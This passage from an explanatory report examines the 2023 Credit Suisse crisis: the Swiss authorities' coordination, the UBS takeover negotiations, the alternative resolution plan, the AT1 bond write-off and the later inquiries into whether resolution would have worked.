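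The parliamentary committee accepted much of this. It blamed the crisis on the bank's directors and managers, and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it. But it noted that FINMA usually set out its demands in letters, sometimes repeating them for years, and very rarely issued formal orders. It also regretted that FINMA had not used its power to declare that the bank no longer offered a guarantee of proper business conduct. The Swiss legal commentary CDBF's *FINMA's admission of helplessness* was harsher. It called FINMA's claim to have used every available means "a terrible admission of powerlessness", and suspected that FINMA had at times lacked firmness. Roger Nordmann, a member of the committee, said in The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK* (2024) that FINMA had been in an "impossible situation" and under pressure to grant the filter.

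FINMA worked hard and found 382 problems, but it still could not change how the bank behaved, so its record is weak evidence that its methods work. This criticism applies most to the period before October 2022. A formal order in the spring to raise capital would have come before clients left. After the tweet, letters or orders to the managers were unlikely to bring those clients back.

### Who knew what

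FINMA could order a resolution on its own authority, but the Federal Council had to approve the state guarantee for the loans. Its seven ministers therefore needed to know how bad the bank's condition was, but for most of the autumn they knew little about it.

The three authorities coordinated through the Committee on Financial Crises, on which senior officials sat, and the Steering Committee, made up of the finance minister and the chairs of the SNB and FINMA. The SNB had begun to treat Credit Suisse as a special case in its 2022 stability report and had discussed the bank's precarious state with FINMA, but neither committee was told at the time. The Committee on Financial Crises received its first briefing on 3 August and the Steering Committee on 23 August. The officials' committee moved to crisis mode on 5 October and later discussed the results of the November valuation exercise. The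 Steering Committee did not discuss them, which the Parliamentary Investigation Committee could not understand.

The Federal Council heard a summary in August and a short update on 26 October. The SNB's chairman gave it its first longer briefing on 2 November, which alarmed it enough to schedule an extraordinary meeting for 4 November. That evening the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, had the meeting cancelled, on the grounds that the situation had settled somewhat and that the Steering Committee no longer wanted the backstop. Maurer briefed his colleagues only orally because he feared leaks. They received their first document on the bank on 1 February 2023, and it was rather general. Bluewin's *Parliamentary commission calls for lessons to be learned from emergency merger* reports that the inquiry concluded Maurer had not fully met his legal duty to inform them.

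From late October, Maurer and the SNB's chairman also held talks with Credit Suisse's chairman outside the official structure, which the participants called "non-meetings". FINMA joined only three of them and objected that they were not binding and involved no demands on the bank. Neither FINMA nor the officials' committee learned of every meeting or of what the participants had discussed. One non-meeting, with the chairman of UBS, was useful because it established early that UBS was willing to take over Credit Suisse.

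By the end of November, the members of the Steering Committee thought Credit Suisse was unlikely to recover through its new strategy. In December, Maurer and the SNB's chairman still publicly supported that strategy, hoping to steady the bank. Maurer left office at the end of the year. He told his successor, Karin Keller-Sutter, that the bank was stable, and repeated this by telephone around Christmas. On 28 December, FINMA's chair warned the SNB's chairman that the bank was in extremely dire condition.

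Maurer's fear of leaks was reasonable, since a document about a possible Credit Suisse bankruptcy could have started another run. But secrecy also meant that the ministers could not study the options in advance. From January, officials worked on estimates of what each option would cost the economy, though they disagreed about whether their task was to choose the best option or only to describe the consequences. They had not finished by mid-March, and the Federal Council had not seen their results. The parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities' uneven knowledge "may have hindered" earlier decisive action.

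## 15 to 19 March 2023: three options and the choice of a takeover

The Steering Committee, chaired by the new finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, met at noon on Wednesday 15 March, as Credit Suisse's share price was collapsing. Its members agreed they needed a solution by Sunday evening, before stock markets reopened. They decided to keep working on every scenario from the winter and to contact both banks about a merger. Most of what is known about the next five days comes from the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, which had to reconstruct some decisions without minutes because nobody took any at the Steering Committee's meetings from 17 to 19 March.

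### Five days of negotiation

The finance ministry set up a crisis unit in the Bernerhof, its headquarters in Bern. At four o'clock that Wednesday, officials met UBS in Zurich, and the UBS chairman gave them one page of conditions. Keller-Sutter called Credit Suisse's managers that evening to tell them what she expected. At about nine, Credit Suisse applied for its first emergency loan.

The two banks first spoke early on Thursday, without result. Officials spent the morning on UBS's list of conditions. They objected most to three demands: central bank money without collateral, a state guarantee against losses, and long-term relief from FINMA's capital and liquidity rules. They told UBS that they could meet some of its conditions only in part and others not at all. UBS eventually won concessions on all three demands. The SNB opened an uncollateralised facility to both banks, the state gave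 the guarantee, and the merged bank has until 2030 at the latest to meet the higher capital requirements that come with its size.

On Thursday afternoon the Federal Council discussed the acute crisis for the first time. It adopted an emergency ordinance that took effect at seven that evening but stayed secret until Sunday. The ordinance allowed the SNB to lend without the usual collateral and created the public liquidity backstop that Switzerland had put off for years. Officials had designed the backstop to support either a takeover or a resolution.

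Early on Friday Credit Suisse sent FINMA an acceptable plan for restructuring the business after a resolution. The bank was running out of money again, and the SNB lent it another CHF 20 billion under the new ordinance. Officials told Credit Suisse's leaders they had two options, a takeover by UBS or "liquidation", a word that the parliamentary committee's English summary seems to use for resolution as well. The Federal Council discussed nationalising the bank, rejected the idea for the time being, and asked for an alternative in case the merger fell through. The Competition Commission, which normally examines large mergers, heard about this one only on Friday. It did not have time to study the merger properly and left the decision to FINMA.

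On Saturday morning FINMA sent near-final resolution documents to the foreign authorities. Its chair asked Sergio Ermotti, a former chief executive of UBS, whether he would run Credit Suisse after a resolution. By the evening the resolution order was ready to sign. Credit Suisse suggested the American asset manager BlackRock as a buyer, but BlackRock's management declined. The Federal Council also heard that day, only orally, what each option might cost the economy, and the parliamentary committee called this extremely late.

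UBS's board agreed to the merger in principle on Saturday afternoon but wanted protection against losses on the businesses it did not intend to keep. Towards evening officials promised a state guarantee, and Keller-Sutter told her colleagues that they had a deal with UBS. Credit Suisse had taken no direct part in negotiating it, and its chairman learned that evening that UBS was offering CHF 1 billion for the whole bank.

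Overnight, Credit Suisse wrote to the government that the terms were unacceptable, objecting to the price and to a broad clause that would let UBS withdraw if Credit Suisse's condition worsened. On Sunday morning, officials warned Credit Suisse's chairman that without a deal the bank would reach the point of non-viability, but they also told him a better price was possible. The Federal Council was willing to increase the state's guarantees if UBS paid more, and it seriously considered forcing the merger. That afternoon the banks agreed on CHF 3 billion. The state therefore took on more risk partly to get Credit Suisse to accept, and the higher price went to Credit Suisse's shareholders.

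At 5.47 p.m. the government received approval from parliament's Finance Delegation, a small committee that can authorise urgent commitments. The leaders of the government, the authorities and both banks then announced the takeover together.

It is uncertain what would have happened without an agreement. FINMA told the FSB that it would have ordered the resolution that day. The parliamentary committee could not establish whether the authorities as a whole would have chosen resolution, nationalisation, a forced sale or bankruptcy. It concluded that they had apparently not agreed on a plan B. Both accounts may be accurate, because FINMA had the legal power to order a resolution, but the loans had to come from the SNB and the guarantee from the Federal Council. The Expert Group on Banking Stability pointed out that the SNB in effect had a veto, because no one could oblige it to lend, but the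 group found no sign that the SNB had threatened to refuse.

### What each option needed

All three options required the SNB to lend very large sums and the state to guarantee part of them. Because Switzerland's ordinary law provided no such backstop, all three also required emergency law.

| Option | Who would bear further losses | Legal basis | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by UBS | UBS, with the state covering up to CHF 9 billion on one portfolio | Emergency law for the loans, the loss guarantee and the removal of shareholder votes | Both boards, Swiss and foreign regulators, the Federal Council and the Finance Delegation |
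| Resolution | The bank's investors, after a bail-in | The Banking Act for the bail-in, emergency law for the loans | FINMA, with recognition abroad; for the guarantee, also the Federal Council and the Finance Delegation |
| Nationalisation | The state | Emergency law for the whole transaction | The Federal Council and, for new guarantees, the Finance Delegation |

The authorities set nationalisation aside early but returned to it in the last days, when the finance ministry prepared it in case the takeover failed. The state would have had to run the bank and carry all its risks. It would also have guaranteed the bank's debts in effect, so it could have faced demands for more capital and more loans. The parliamentary committee regretted that the Federal Office of Justice, which checks whether emergency ordinances are lawful, became involved so late.

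Bankruptcy was also a legal option, with the Swiss emergency plan keeping domestic services running, but nobody in government wanted it. Credit Suisse held 14% of domestic deposits and 13% of domestic loans at the end of 2021. Hundreds of thousands of customers, many of them small companies, could have lost access to much of their money, some of it for years. The government feared a "grounding" of the economy, a word the Swiss associate with the day in 2001 when their national airline ran out of cash and its planes could not fly.

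None of the three options combined a resolution with a sale to UBS. FINMA could in principle have taken control of Credit Suisse, written off its shares and AT1 bonds, imposed some losses on the holders of bail-in bonds, and sold the bank to UBS. The owners would have borne losses, and customers would have had a strong new bank. But the FSB found that the authorities had never actively planned to transfer a whole G-SIB to a buyer in a resolution, because they considered it too large and complex. The sale would also still have needed emergency law to go ahead without a vote by UBS's shareholders, since resolution powers do not extend to the buyer's owners. So the officials had to choose between a resolution that wiped out Credit Suisse's shareholders but left the bank on its own, and a takeover by a strong buyer that paid those shareholders.

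### Monday morning under the resolution plan

If FINMA had signed the order on Sunday, Credit Suisse's shareholders and the holders of its AT1 bonds and other capital instruments would have lost their entire investment. FINMA would have converted all CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds into new shares. On Monday 20 March the bank would have opened under its own name, with new managers, the former bail-in bondholders as its owners, and access to CHF 100 billion of state-guaranteed loans from the SNB. The Expert Group on Banking Stability thought foreign buyers as well as UBS might have bought the businesses the bank then sold.

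Readers can check the FSB's CET1 ratio of about 44% against published figures. The Swiss National Bank's *Financial Stability Report 2023* gives Credit Suisse's CET1 capital at the end of March 2023 as CHF 49.4 billion and its risk-weighted assets as CHF 244 billion. The capital figure includes a gain of about CHF 15 billion from writing off the bank's AT1 bonds. Without that gain, it would have been CHF 34.4 billion.

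| Step | CET1 capital (CHF billion) | CET1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Before any write-off | 34.4 | 14.1% |
| After writing off the AT1 bonds | 49.4 | 20.2% |
| After converting the bail-in bonds | 106.4 | 43.6% |

The first line matches the 14.1% the group reported for the end of 2022, so the March figures are a reasonable substitute for those FINMA used over the weekend. The result rounds to the FSB's 44%.

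The basic CET1 requirement was 9.3% of risk-weighted assets, or about CHF 23 billion. Credit Suisse could therefore have lost about another CHF 84 billion before falling below it. Its losses from 2012 to 2022 totalled CHF 32.3 billion, so even a very expensive restructuring would have been unlikely to use up the CHF 84 billion.

The conversion would not have brought in any cash. On Monday 20 March, Credit Suisse drew CHF 100 billion from the SNB even though UBS had publicly committed to buying it. Without a buyer, it would probably have needed at least as much.

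### The terms of the takeover

UBS paid CHF 3 billion for Credit Suisse in its own shares. The emergency ordinance let the merger go ahead without the votes by both banks' shareholders that Swiss merger law would otherwise have required. The government argued that waiting for two general meetings would have prevented it from stabilising Credit Suisse immediately. UBS's board still had to agree, and it remained responsible to its shareholders. FINMA also instructed Credit Suisse to write off its AT1 bonds, so the holders of those bonds received nothing, even though Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares.

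The state guarantee covered a portfolio of assets, about 3% of the merged bank's total, that UBS did not want and could not value properly in a few days. UBS would bear the first CHF 5 billion of losses and the state the next 9 billion. If losses exceeded CHF 14 billion, the two sides would negotiate, and the state would need a new legal basis and parliament's approval to pay more. The state would owe nothing until UBS had disposed of every asset and established the final loss.

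The SNB's loans were much larger.

| Type of loan | The SNB's protection | Limit (CHF billion) | Drawn (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing facilities | Collateral | 48 | 48 |
| Additional emergency loans (ELA+) | Priority in bankruptcy | 100 | 50 |
| Public liquidity backstop | Priority in bankruptcy and a state guarantee | 100 | 70 |
| Total | | 248 | 168 |

The loan limits and the CHF 9 billion loss guarantee add up to CHF 257 billion, the parliamentary committee's figure for total public support. The SNB and the government set the limits so that the loans and the bank's own reserves could together cover virtually all its short-term debts. In a bankruptcy, the SNB would have been repaid after employees' wages and insured deposits but before most other creditors. Before Credit Suisse could use the backstop, it had to exhaust its other sources of cash, and FINMA had to confirm that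 the bank was solvent or would be made solvent.

### What the state lost or earned

Credit Suisse repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May 2023, and the takeover closed on 12 June. The ELA+ programme ended on 10 August, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Switzerland*, a page in Yale University's collection of case studies on financial rescues. On 11 August UBS gave up both the loss guarantee and the backstop because it had reviewed the portfolio and decided that it did not need the protection.

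The state paid out nothing on either guarantee. It received CHF 40 million for the loss guarantee and CHF 153 million for the backstop, while the SNB received CHF 61 million in risk premiums. The state and the SNB each charged a premium of 1.5% a year on the guaranteed loans that the bank had drawn. At that rate, CHF 61 million is about three weeks' premium on the full CHF 70 billion, so Credit Suisse must have repaid much of the money well before the end of May. The rest of the state's income from the backstop, about CHF 92 million, came from a fee on the whole CHF 100 billion limit, whether or not the bank used it.

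The risk may have been large despite the profit. The government thought it was more likely to lose money on the CHF 9 billion guarantee than on the loans, and it agreed to the guarantee before anyone had valued the portfolio carefully. A resolution would have needed similar loans but not this guarantee, because the former bondholders would have absorbed the losses. Parliament later refused to approve the supplementary budget that contained the two guarantees, as Heidelberger records in a chronicle of Swiss politics. The vote was only symbolic, because the Finance Delegation had already consented and the state had signed its contract with the SNB.

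### Why the authorities preferred the takeover

The government gave its reasons in the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft über den Nachtrag Ia zum Voranschlag 2023* (2023), the dispatch of 29 March that asked parliament to approve the guarantees. It wrote the dispatch ten days after the takeover, to defend a decision it could no longer change. It also had a legal reason to play down the alternatives, because the Swiss constitution lets the government use emergency law only if ordinary law provides no equally suitable measure, and the bail-in was a measure of ordinary law. The dispatch describes resolution and bankruptcy as "clearly less suitable". Still, its arguments are serious, and officials had raised some of them on the evening of the takeover.

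The first was that customers would not have come back. By the weekend they had lost so much trust in Credit Suisse that the government thought it highly questionable whether new capital and a FINMA-appointed administrator could restore it. The bank had met its capital requirements, but in the SNB's view customers left because they and the markets doubted that it could make a profit, repair its reputation and carry out a complicated restructuring. More capital would have helped it survive losses in the meantime, but it would still have had to persuade people that it could succeed. FINMA's Urban Angehrn said in April that "the surviving bank would still have been Credit Suisse", and that resolution would have damaged its reputation further. If the withdrawals had continued, the resolution would have failed, and the authorities, having already used up the bail-in bonds, would have been left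 with bankruptcy or nationalisation.

The takeover gave Credit Suisse a profitable owner that customers already trusted, which a bail-in could not have done. Withdrawals slowed soon after the announcement. The price of insuring Credit Suisse's debt against default, which had risen above 10% of the insured sum per year on 15 March, gradually fell towards the price for UBS. This is good evidence that the takeover worked, but it cannot show whether customers would also have stayed with a recapitalised Credit Suisse backed by CHF 100 billion of guaranteed loans.

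The authorities also feared what a bail-in would do to other banks. It would have imposed losses on the holders of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds, mostly institutions such as insurers, pension schemes and investment funds. Investors might then have sold similar bonds issued by other large banks, making it harder for those banks to fund themselves. Avgouleas and Goodhart had warned of this kind of contagion years earlier. The first bail-in of a G-SIB would have come within days of several American bank failures. Thomas Jordan, the SNB's chairman, said at the press conference on 19 March that resolution would be "anything but helpful" in such a fragile market. He later said it could have triggered a global financial crisis. Keller-Sutter added that Switzerland had a responsibility beyond its own borders. According to the parliamentary committee, Swiss officials also believed that their foreign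 counterparts were pressing for a merger and expected a serious financial meltdown if Credit Suisse were liquidated.

In its letter to the presidents of both chambers on 19 March, the Finance Delegation cited studies that put the cumulative cost of a systemically important bank's bankruptcy at between 19% and 158% of a year's economic output (FinDel, 2023). For Switzerland, even the lowest estimate came to CHF 146 billion, more than the CHF 109 billion of guarantees, which might never cost anything. These estimates are a strong argument for preventing a bankruptcy, but they do not help to choose between the takeover and the resolution, because both were meant to prevent one.

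The third argument was that a takeover offered more certainty. The authorities wanted to be able to tell customers and markets by Monday morning what would become of Credit Suisse. With a takeover, they could say that UBS was buying the bank and that the SNB would provide whatever cash it needed until the purchase was complete. After a bail-in, they would have had to explain who the new owners were, which businesses would close and why the restructuring would succeed this time, while investors prepared to sue.

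The takeover also left more time for the legal work. UBS had to register the shares it was issuing to Credit Suisse's American shareholders, and had almost three months to do so while the announcement and the loans kept the bank stable. A bail-in would have had to take effect at once, so it would have relied on an exemption from the American registration rules. FINMA was reasonably confident that the exemption applied, but the takeover did not depend on it.

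These arguments were specific to March 2023, and later inquiries examined whether they were sound. FINMA also gave the FSB a more general reason, that resolution should always be a last resort, used only if no other measure promised the same stabilising effect. An authority that takes this view can prepare a resolution thoroughly, fully intend to carry it out, and still set it aside if an acceptable buyer agrees in time. UBS agreed on Sunday afternoon, and FINMA did not sign the resolution order.

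## March 2023: the AT1 bonds are wiped out while shareholders are paid

On the night of Sunday 19 March 2023, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, rather than issuing the resolution order it had been drafting since October. The bonds had a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), a press release on the judgment that later annulled the write-off. The write-off reversed the usual ranking of bondholders above shareholders, because UBS was still paying the shareholders CHF 3 billion.

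### What the bondholders had bought

FINMA (2023) listed 13 publicly issued bonds, which Credit Suisse had sold between December 2013 and June 2022 at interest rates from 3% to 9.75%. Credit Suisse (2022) set out the terms of the newest, a USD 1.65 billion issue, in an information memorandum for investors. It paid 9.75% a year at first, and the rate would later reset to 6.383 percentage points above the yield on US government bonds. The bond had no maturity date, though the bank could choose to repay it on certain dates. The bank could also skip interest payments without defaulting or owing the missed interest later. Two rating agencies expected to rate the bond below investment grade. The minimum purchase was USD 200,000, and Credit Suisse ruled out sales to ordinary savers in the EU and the UK.

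Either of two events would wipe the bond out. The first was a fall in the bank's CET1 ratio below 7%, which nobody argues happened, since the ratio was about 14%. The second was a "viability event", which the contract defined in two ways.

Under the first definition, FINMA had to find that writing off the bond was essential to save the bank from insolvency, together with writing off or converting every other capital instrument that allowed it. The second definition concerned state support and had four conditions:

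- The usual ways of improving the bank's capital were inadequate or unfeasible.
- The public sector had irrevocably committed extraordinary support.
- The support had, or would imminently have, "the effect of improving CSG's capital adequacy" (CSG was Credit Suisse Group, the holding company).
- FINMA judged that without this support the bank would have become insolvent, or unable to pay a material part of its debts or carry on its business.

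After either event, the bond's value would fall permanently to zero, and its holders would also lose any unpaid interest. If the bank went into liquidation before any such event, however, the bondholders would rank ahead of the shareholders. Wang (2023), in *CoCo Bonds*, a set of slides from the week after the takeover, pointed out that investors had priced these bonds as debt while regulators counted them as capital. (CoCo, short for contingent convertible, is another name for such bonds.)

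### Write-off or conversion

Unlike some AT1 bonds, Credit Suisse's could not convert into shares, which makes a large difference to the shareholders. The invented bank from the start of this report had 5 billion francs of CET1 capital, 2 billion of AT1 bonds and 50 billion of risk-weighted assets. If 2 billion of its company loans become worthless, its CET1 capital falls to 3 billion, or 6.25% of the remaining risk-weighted assets, below the 7% trigger.

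| Billion francs | Before the loss | After the loss | If the AT1 bonds are written off | If they convert into shares at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shareholders' stake | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| AT1 bondholders' stake | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CET1 ratio | 10% | 6.25% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The two methods restore the bank's capital equally well, but the write-off gives the shareholders back everything they had lost, at the bondholders' expense. A resolution avoids this because the authority cancels the old shares as well.

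*What Are Additional Tier 1 (AT1) Bonds and How Do They Function?*, a Swiss law firm's article in MLL News, argues that the legislator intended this advantage for shareholders and that it is why such bonds pay so much interest. FINMA likewise stressed that Swiss AT1 bonds are meant to absorb losses before a bank has used up its equity. A bond that absorbed losses only after the shareholders had lost everything would do little to keep a bank open.

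Bonds issued in the EU and the UK also have a capital-ratio trigger, as Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023) explains. The minimum is 5.125% under EU rules, while the British supervisor requires 7% or more. Bondholders there could in theory also lose money before shareholders, but many banks would reach the point of non-viability before their capital ratio fell that far, as Credit Suisse did.

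The rules differ more once a bank reaches that point. International standards require that authorities have the power to write off or convert AT1 bonds when a bank is no longer viable or needs public support. A country can provide for this in its laws or in the bond contracts. Switzerland used the contracts, and their viability clauses allowed a write-off even if shareholders lost nothing. The EU and the UK used legislation that requires the authority to impose losses on shareholders first, even outside a formal resolution. Slaughter and May therefore concluded that the treatment of Credit Suisse's bondholders reflected Swiss rules and not the nature of AT1 bonds.

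### Sunday evening

The Federal Administrative Court's *B-2334/2023* (2025), the judgment that annulled the order, reconstructs the events from emails. At 4.24 p.m., while the price of the takeover was still being settled, Credit Suisse urged FINMA not to trigger the write-off. The bank argued that the planned support would provide liquidity and confidence, not capital, and that writing off the bonds would bring in almost no cash. It warned that banks would find such bonds hard to sell in future if FINMA wiped them out in "a mere liquidity crisis". It also said that UBS's offer did not take the write-off into account, so the write-off would be a gift of about CHF 16 billion to UBS's shareholders, and that the issue was putting the deal at risk.

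FINMA replied at 6.24 p.m. that it would impose the write-off by formal order unless the bank triggered it immediately. Twenty minutes later, Credit Suisse asked for the order. This gave the bank some protection against the bondholders, because it could later argue that it had only obeyed its supervisor.

At 8 p.m. an amendment to the emergency ordinance of 16 March came into force. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance on Additional Liquidity Assistance Loans* (2023) now had an article 5a, a single sentence that allowed FINMA to order a bank to write down its AT1 capital when the state-guaranteed loans were approved. The article did not mention the bond contracts, the bank's capital adequacy or its shareholders. The amendment also contained the rules on shareholder votes and the loss guarantee for UBS.

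FINMA emailed its order at 10.01 p.m. The order required Credit Suisse to write off every AT1 instrument and notify the holders without delay. It took effect immediately, and an appeal would not delay it. The bank confirmed on Monday that it had complied. It also asked FINMA to spare its contingent capital awards, a form of staff pay that the write-off could also wipe out. FINMA refused on 22 March.

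The next day FINMA publicly explained its decision, citing both the contracts and article 5a. It said the contractual conditions for a write-off had been met because the loans the state guaranteed on 19 March were extraordinary government support. FINMA did not write off the bank's Tier 2 bonds, the subordinated debt ranking just above AT1. According to the pensions magazine IPE, the finance ministry added that FINMA could use article 5a in a takeover if the bank would have become insolvent without the takeover.

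### Can a loan improve a bank's capital?

FINMA's public explanation omitted one of the four contractual conditions, which was whether the support had improved Credit Suisse's capital adequacy. Sabrina Fox, a specialist in bond contracts quoted in ION Analytics' *Credit Suisse AT1 viability-event fine print points to write-down risk*, noticed the omission. FINMA did address this condition in the order itself, writing that the loans had "a direct positive effect on the liquidity and capital situation", according to Investment International, which cites a copy seen by the *Financial Times*.

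A loan adds equal amounts of cash and debt, so it leaves a bank's capital unchanged. FINMA's position makes more sense if one considers what would have happened without the loan. In the first section's example of a run, an emergency loan would have prevented the forced sales that wiped out the bank's capital. A legal commentary, CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), similarly argues that Credit Suisse met the formal requirements but no longer had enough capital for the market to trust it, and that the withdrawals would sooner or later have damaged its equity.

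But the contract required support that improved the bank's capital adequacy, and preventing future losses does not obviously do that. The CHF 9 billion guarantee was closer to a capital injection, but it went to UBS. The bondholders had the better argument on the contract's wording alone.

FINMA's case was stronger on the purpose of the bonds. Swiss capital rules required banks to write off or convert AT1 bonds before using public support, at the latest. They did not require the support to improve the bank's capital. Credit Suisse's contracts added that condition, so their trigger was narrower than the law required. finews.asia's *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue* points out that FINMA had to approve the trigger before the bank could sell the bonds. FINMA was therefore partly responsible for the wording that later caused it trouble.

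The contract's first definition of a viability event would not have solved the problem, because it required the bank to write off or convert all its eligible capital instruments together. According to Slaughter and May, at least one of Credit Suisse's Tier 2 bonds had similar triggers, but FINMA did not have any of the Tier 2 bonds written off or converted.

Article 5a avoided these difficulties, if it was valid. One lawyer quoted by ION Analytics asked why the government had changed the law if the contracts already allowed the write-off. Fox thought that FINMA might have wanted a second legal basis, and that this did not prove it doubted the first. Credit Suisse had disputed FINMA's reading of the contracts more than three hours before article 5a came into force, so a second basis was a sensible precaution even for a regulator confident of its case. But the government had changed the rules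 for investors' bonds on a Sunday evening, when they could no longer sell. Fox noted that the bank's risk warnings had covered even this possibility.

### What the bondholders lost

The bondholders included the Qatar Investment Authority and the fund managers Pimco, Invesco and BlackRock, according to a post by the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI). The law firm Quinn Emanuel announced on 21 March that it was talking to holders of a significant share of the bonds about legal action. BNN Bloomberg reported that Credit Suisse had once shown investors a presentation in which shareholders took losses first. Klaas Knot, the president of the Dutch central bank, said he had not seen an explanation of why the Swiss authorities had written off the AT1 bonds completely but not the shares.

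FINMA later answered in court that the bonds would have been lost whichever option the authorities chose. UBS agreed, arguing that nationalisation would have triggered the state-support clause. In a bankruptcy, the AT1 bondholders would have had to wait until each of the bank's subsidiaries had paid its own creditors, because the company that issued the bonds owned only shares in those subsidiaries.

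FINMA was probably right that the bondholders would have received no money in a resolution, but they would have had more legal protection. The Banking Act lets FINMA reduce creditors' claims in a resolution only if it first wipes out the share capital. Bondholders could also have challenged the plan in court and argued for a smaller reduction. The authorities arranged the takeover outside a resolution, so these rules did not apply. They could write off the AT1 bonds under the bond contracts and emergency law, but they needed Credit Suisse's board to agree to the sale, and the board would not agree without a payment to shareholders.

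| Scenario | AT1 bondholders (CHF billion) | Share of face value | Shareholders (CHF billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover as it happened | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| Resolution under FINMA's plan | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Takeover at the same price, with bondholders paid first | 3 | 18% | 0 |
| Takeover without a write-off | Claims of 16.5 on UBS | Up to 100% | 3 or less |

The third line divides the CHF 3 billion purchase price by the CHF 16.5 billion owed on the bonds. Even if the authorities had followed the usual order of losses, bondholders would have lost more than four fifths of their investment. They would have done better by selling just before the weekend, when the bonds traded at about 30% of face value, according to CDBF. At that price, the bonds were worth about CHF 5 billion in total.

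Investors paying 30% of face value must therefore have thought that the bonds might survive. If they expected either full repayment or nothing, the price implied roughly a 30% chance of full repayment. According to the ECGI post, the price did not reflect the risk of a write-off until the authorities announced it, but that is hard to reconcile with so deep a discount. One of the bonds, with a 4.5% coupon, had traded at about 56% of face value at the start of 2023, and dealers still quoted it at around 5% after the write-off. Wang attributed the remaining value to bets that the takeover would fail and Credit Suisse would go bankrupt. Some buyers may also have been betting on the lawsuits.

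If the bondholders had been paid ahead of the shareholders, they would have received at most the CHF 3 billion that UBS paid for the shares. Their other complaint, that no viability event had occurred, was worth far more to them, because without a write-off UBS would have taken on the bonds along with the rest of Credit Suisse's debts. UBS might then have offered less for the shares or refused to buy the bank.

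CDBF thinks that without the write-off, the merger would have collapsed or the state would have had to guarantee more. It adds the write-off to the CHF 9 billion state guarantee to get a cushion of CHF 25 billion, which it says UBS's board needed to accept the deal. This is hard to reconcile with Credit Suisse's email, which said that UBS's offer did not take the write-off into account and that the write-off endangered the deal. But Credit Suisse was still bargaining for a higher price when it sent the email, so it had a reason to stress how much UBS would gain. UBS gave up the state guarantee in August, which suggests that it did not need the full cushion, but by then it had benefited from the write-off for months.

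### Other banks' bonds

Investors in other banks' AT1 bonds quickly asked whether the same could happen to them. The bonds' prices fell by 7% to 15% of face value on the morning of Monday 20 March, according to a fund manager at TwentyFour Asset Management quoted by IPE.

The same day, the European Banking Authority, the EU's resolution authority and the European Central Bank's supervisors welcomed the Swiss measures in a joint statement, but said that in the EU "common equity instruments are the first ones to absorb losses" (EBA, 2023). They would require AT1 bonds to be written down only after shareholders had lost everything. The Bank of England said that British AT1 bonds also ranked ahead of shares, and that the law set a "clear statutory order" of losses (BNN Bloomberg). The Bank had followed that order a few days earlier when it resolved Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary.

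By 23 March, AT1 bonds of BNP Paribas and Barclays had partly recovered, though they remained more than 10 points below their February highs. UBS's bonds lagged, which makes sense because they were subject to the same Swiss authorities. UBS could not easily do without this kind of funding. It had USD 12.9 billion of AT1 bonds outstanding, equal to 28.3% of its CET1 capital, according to Bloomberg data in another ECGI post. For BNP Paribas the figure was 12.7%.

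The higher cost of new AT1 bonds also affected holders of existing ones. Investors usually expect a bank to repay such a bond at the first opportunity, but a bank that does so may have to sell a new one to replace the capital. On 20 March the German bank Aareal said it would not repay a EUR 300 million bond at the next opportunity. Four days later Deutsche Pfandbriefbank made the same decision about its own EUR 300 million bond, citing market conditions and cost among its reasons. Its bondholders would have to wait until at least April 2028 to be repaid. One investor told ION Analytics that banks would find it very difficult to repay their AT1 bonds for at least six months, and another doubted that the old buyers would return.

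Some economists defended FINMA. Kartasheva, Bolton and Jiang (2023) called its decision "a healthy precedent" in *The Credit Suisse CoCo Wipeout*, which examined the design of the bonds and why foreign regulators disagreed with the Swiss. In a separate post, Bolton and Kartasheva wrote that, of all the tools created for banks that are too big to fail, these bonds seemed to have worked exactly as intended. They recommended giving a larger role to capital that authorities can use before a bank fails.

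The write-off created a large amount of capital overnight without a resolution, but it did not stop the withdrawals, and Credit Suisse still drew heavily on the central bank the next day. The new capital mainly made the bank safer for UBS to take over. The write-off also made the price of future AT1 bonds depend on how investors expected officials to act over a weekend, which is harder to judge than a capital ratio.

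The government avoided a resolution partly because it feared that losses on Credit Suisse's bonds would spread to other banks. The authorities imposed CHF 16.5 billion of losses on bondholders anyway. Similar bonds fell sharply, then recovered part of the fall within four days. Some of the fall came from wiping out bondholders while paying shareholders, which a resolution would have avoided. But a resolution would also have converted CHF 57 billion of bail-in bonds, which investors considered much safer than AT1 bonds, without the announcement of a UBS takeover to reassure the market.

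## 2023 to 2024: the inquiries ask whether the plan would have worked

Between May 2023 and December 2024, five inquiries examined the decision. Three of them questioned the officials involved, and all three agreed that FINMA could have signed the resolution order on 19 March. It was much harder to establish whether the order would have saved the bank.

The finance ministry commissioned the first inquiry from economists at the University of St.Gallen. *Reformbedarf in der Regulierung von «Too Big to Fail» Banken* (Ammann, Käfer and Wiest, 2023) used only public information and made no legal assessment. It concluded that the existing resolution regime was not suited to calming a banking panic. The Expert Group on Banking Stability reported in September 2023, after fifteen interviews with institutions and individuals involved in managing the crisis. It left open whether the plan could have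 worked, although most of the people it interviewed thought the risks could be overcome.

The ministry also received an opinion from Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard professor who had overseen bank supervision at the Federal Reserve. In *Swiss Too-Big-To-Fail Approach and the Feasibility of Resolution*, Tarullo (2023) looked mainly at what would happen if UBS got into trouble. He saw "a very good chance" that the authorities would again decline to use their plan, however well they prepared it.

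The FSB was the most confident. In October 2023 it reported that it had found no material obstacles remaining to a resolution, and that the foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to support one. But the FSB was reviewing its own standard, in consultation with the authorities that had handled the failures. The Parliamentary Investigation Committee was more independent and had much better access. It held 79 hearings, read internal records and called in ten outside experts. In December 2024 it concluded that the resolution had been a viable and realistic alternative, and that the takeover had also been appropriate in the circumstances.

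### Would the run have stopped?

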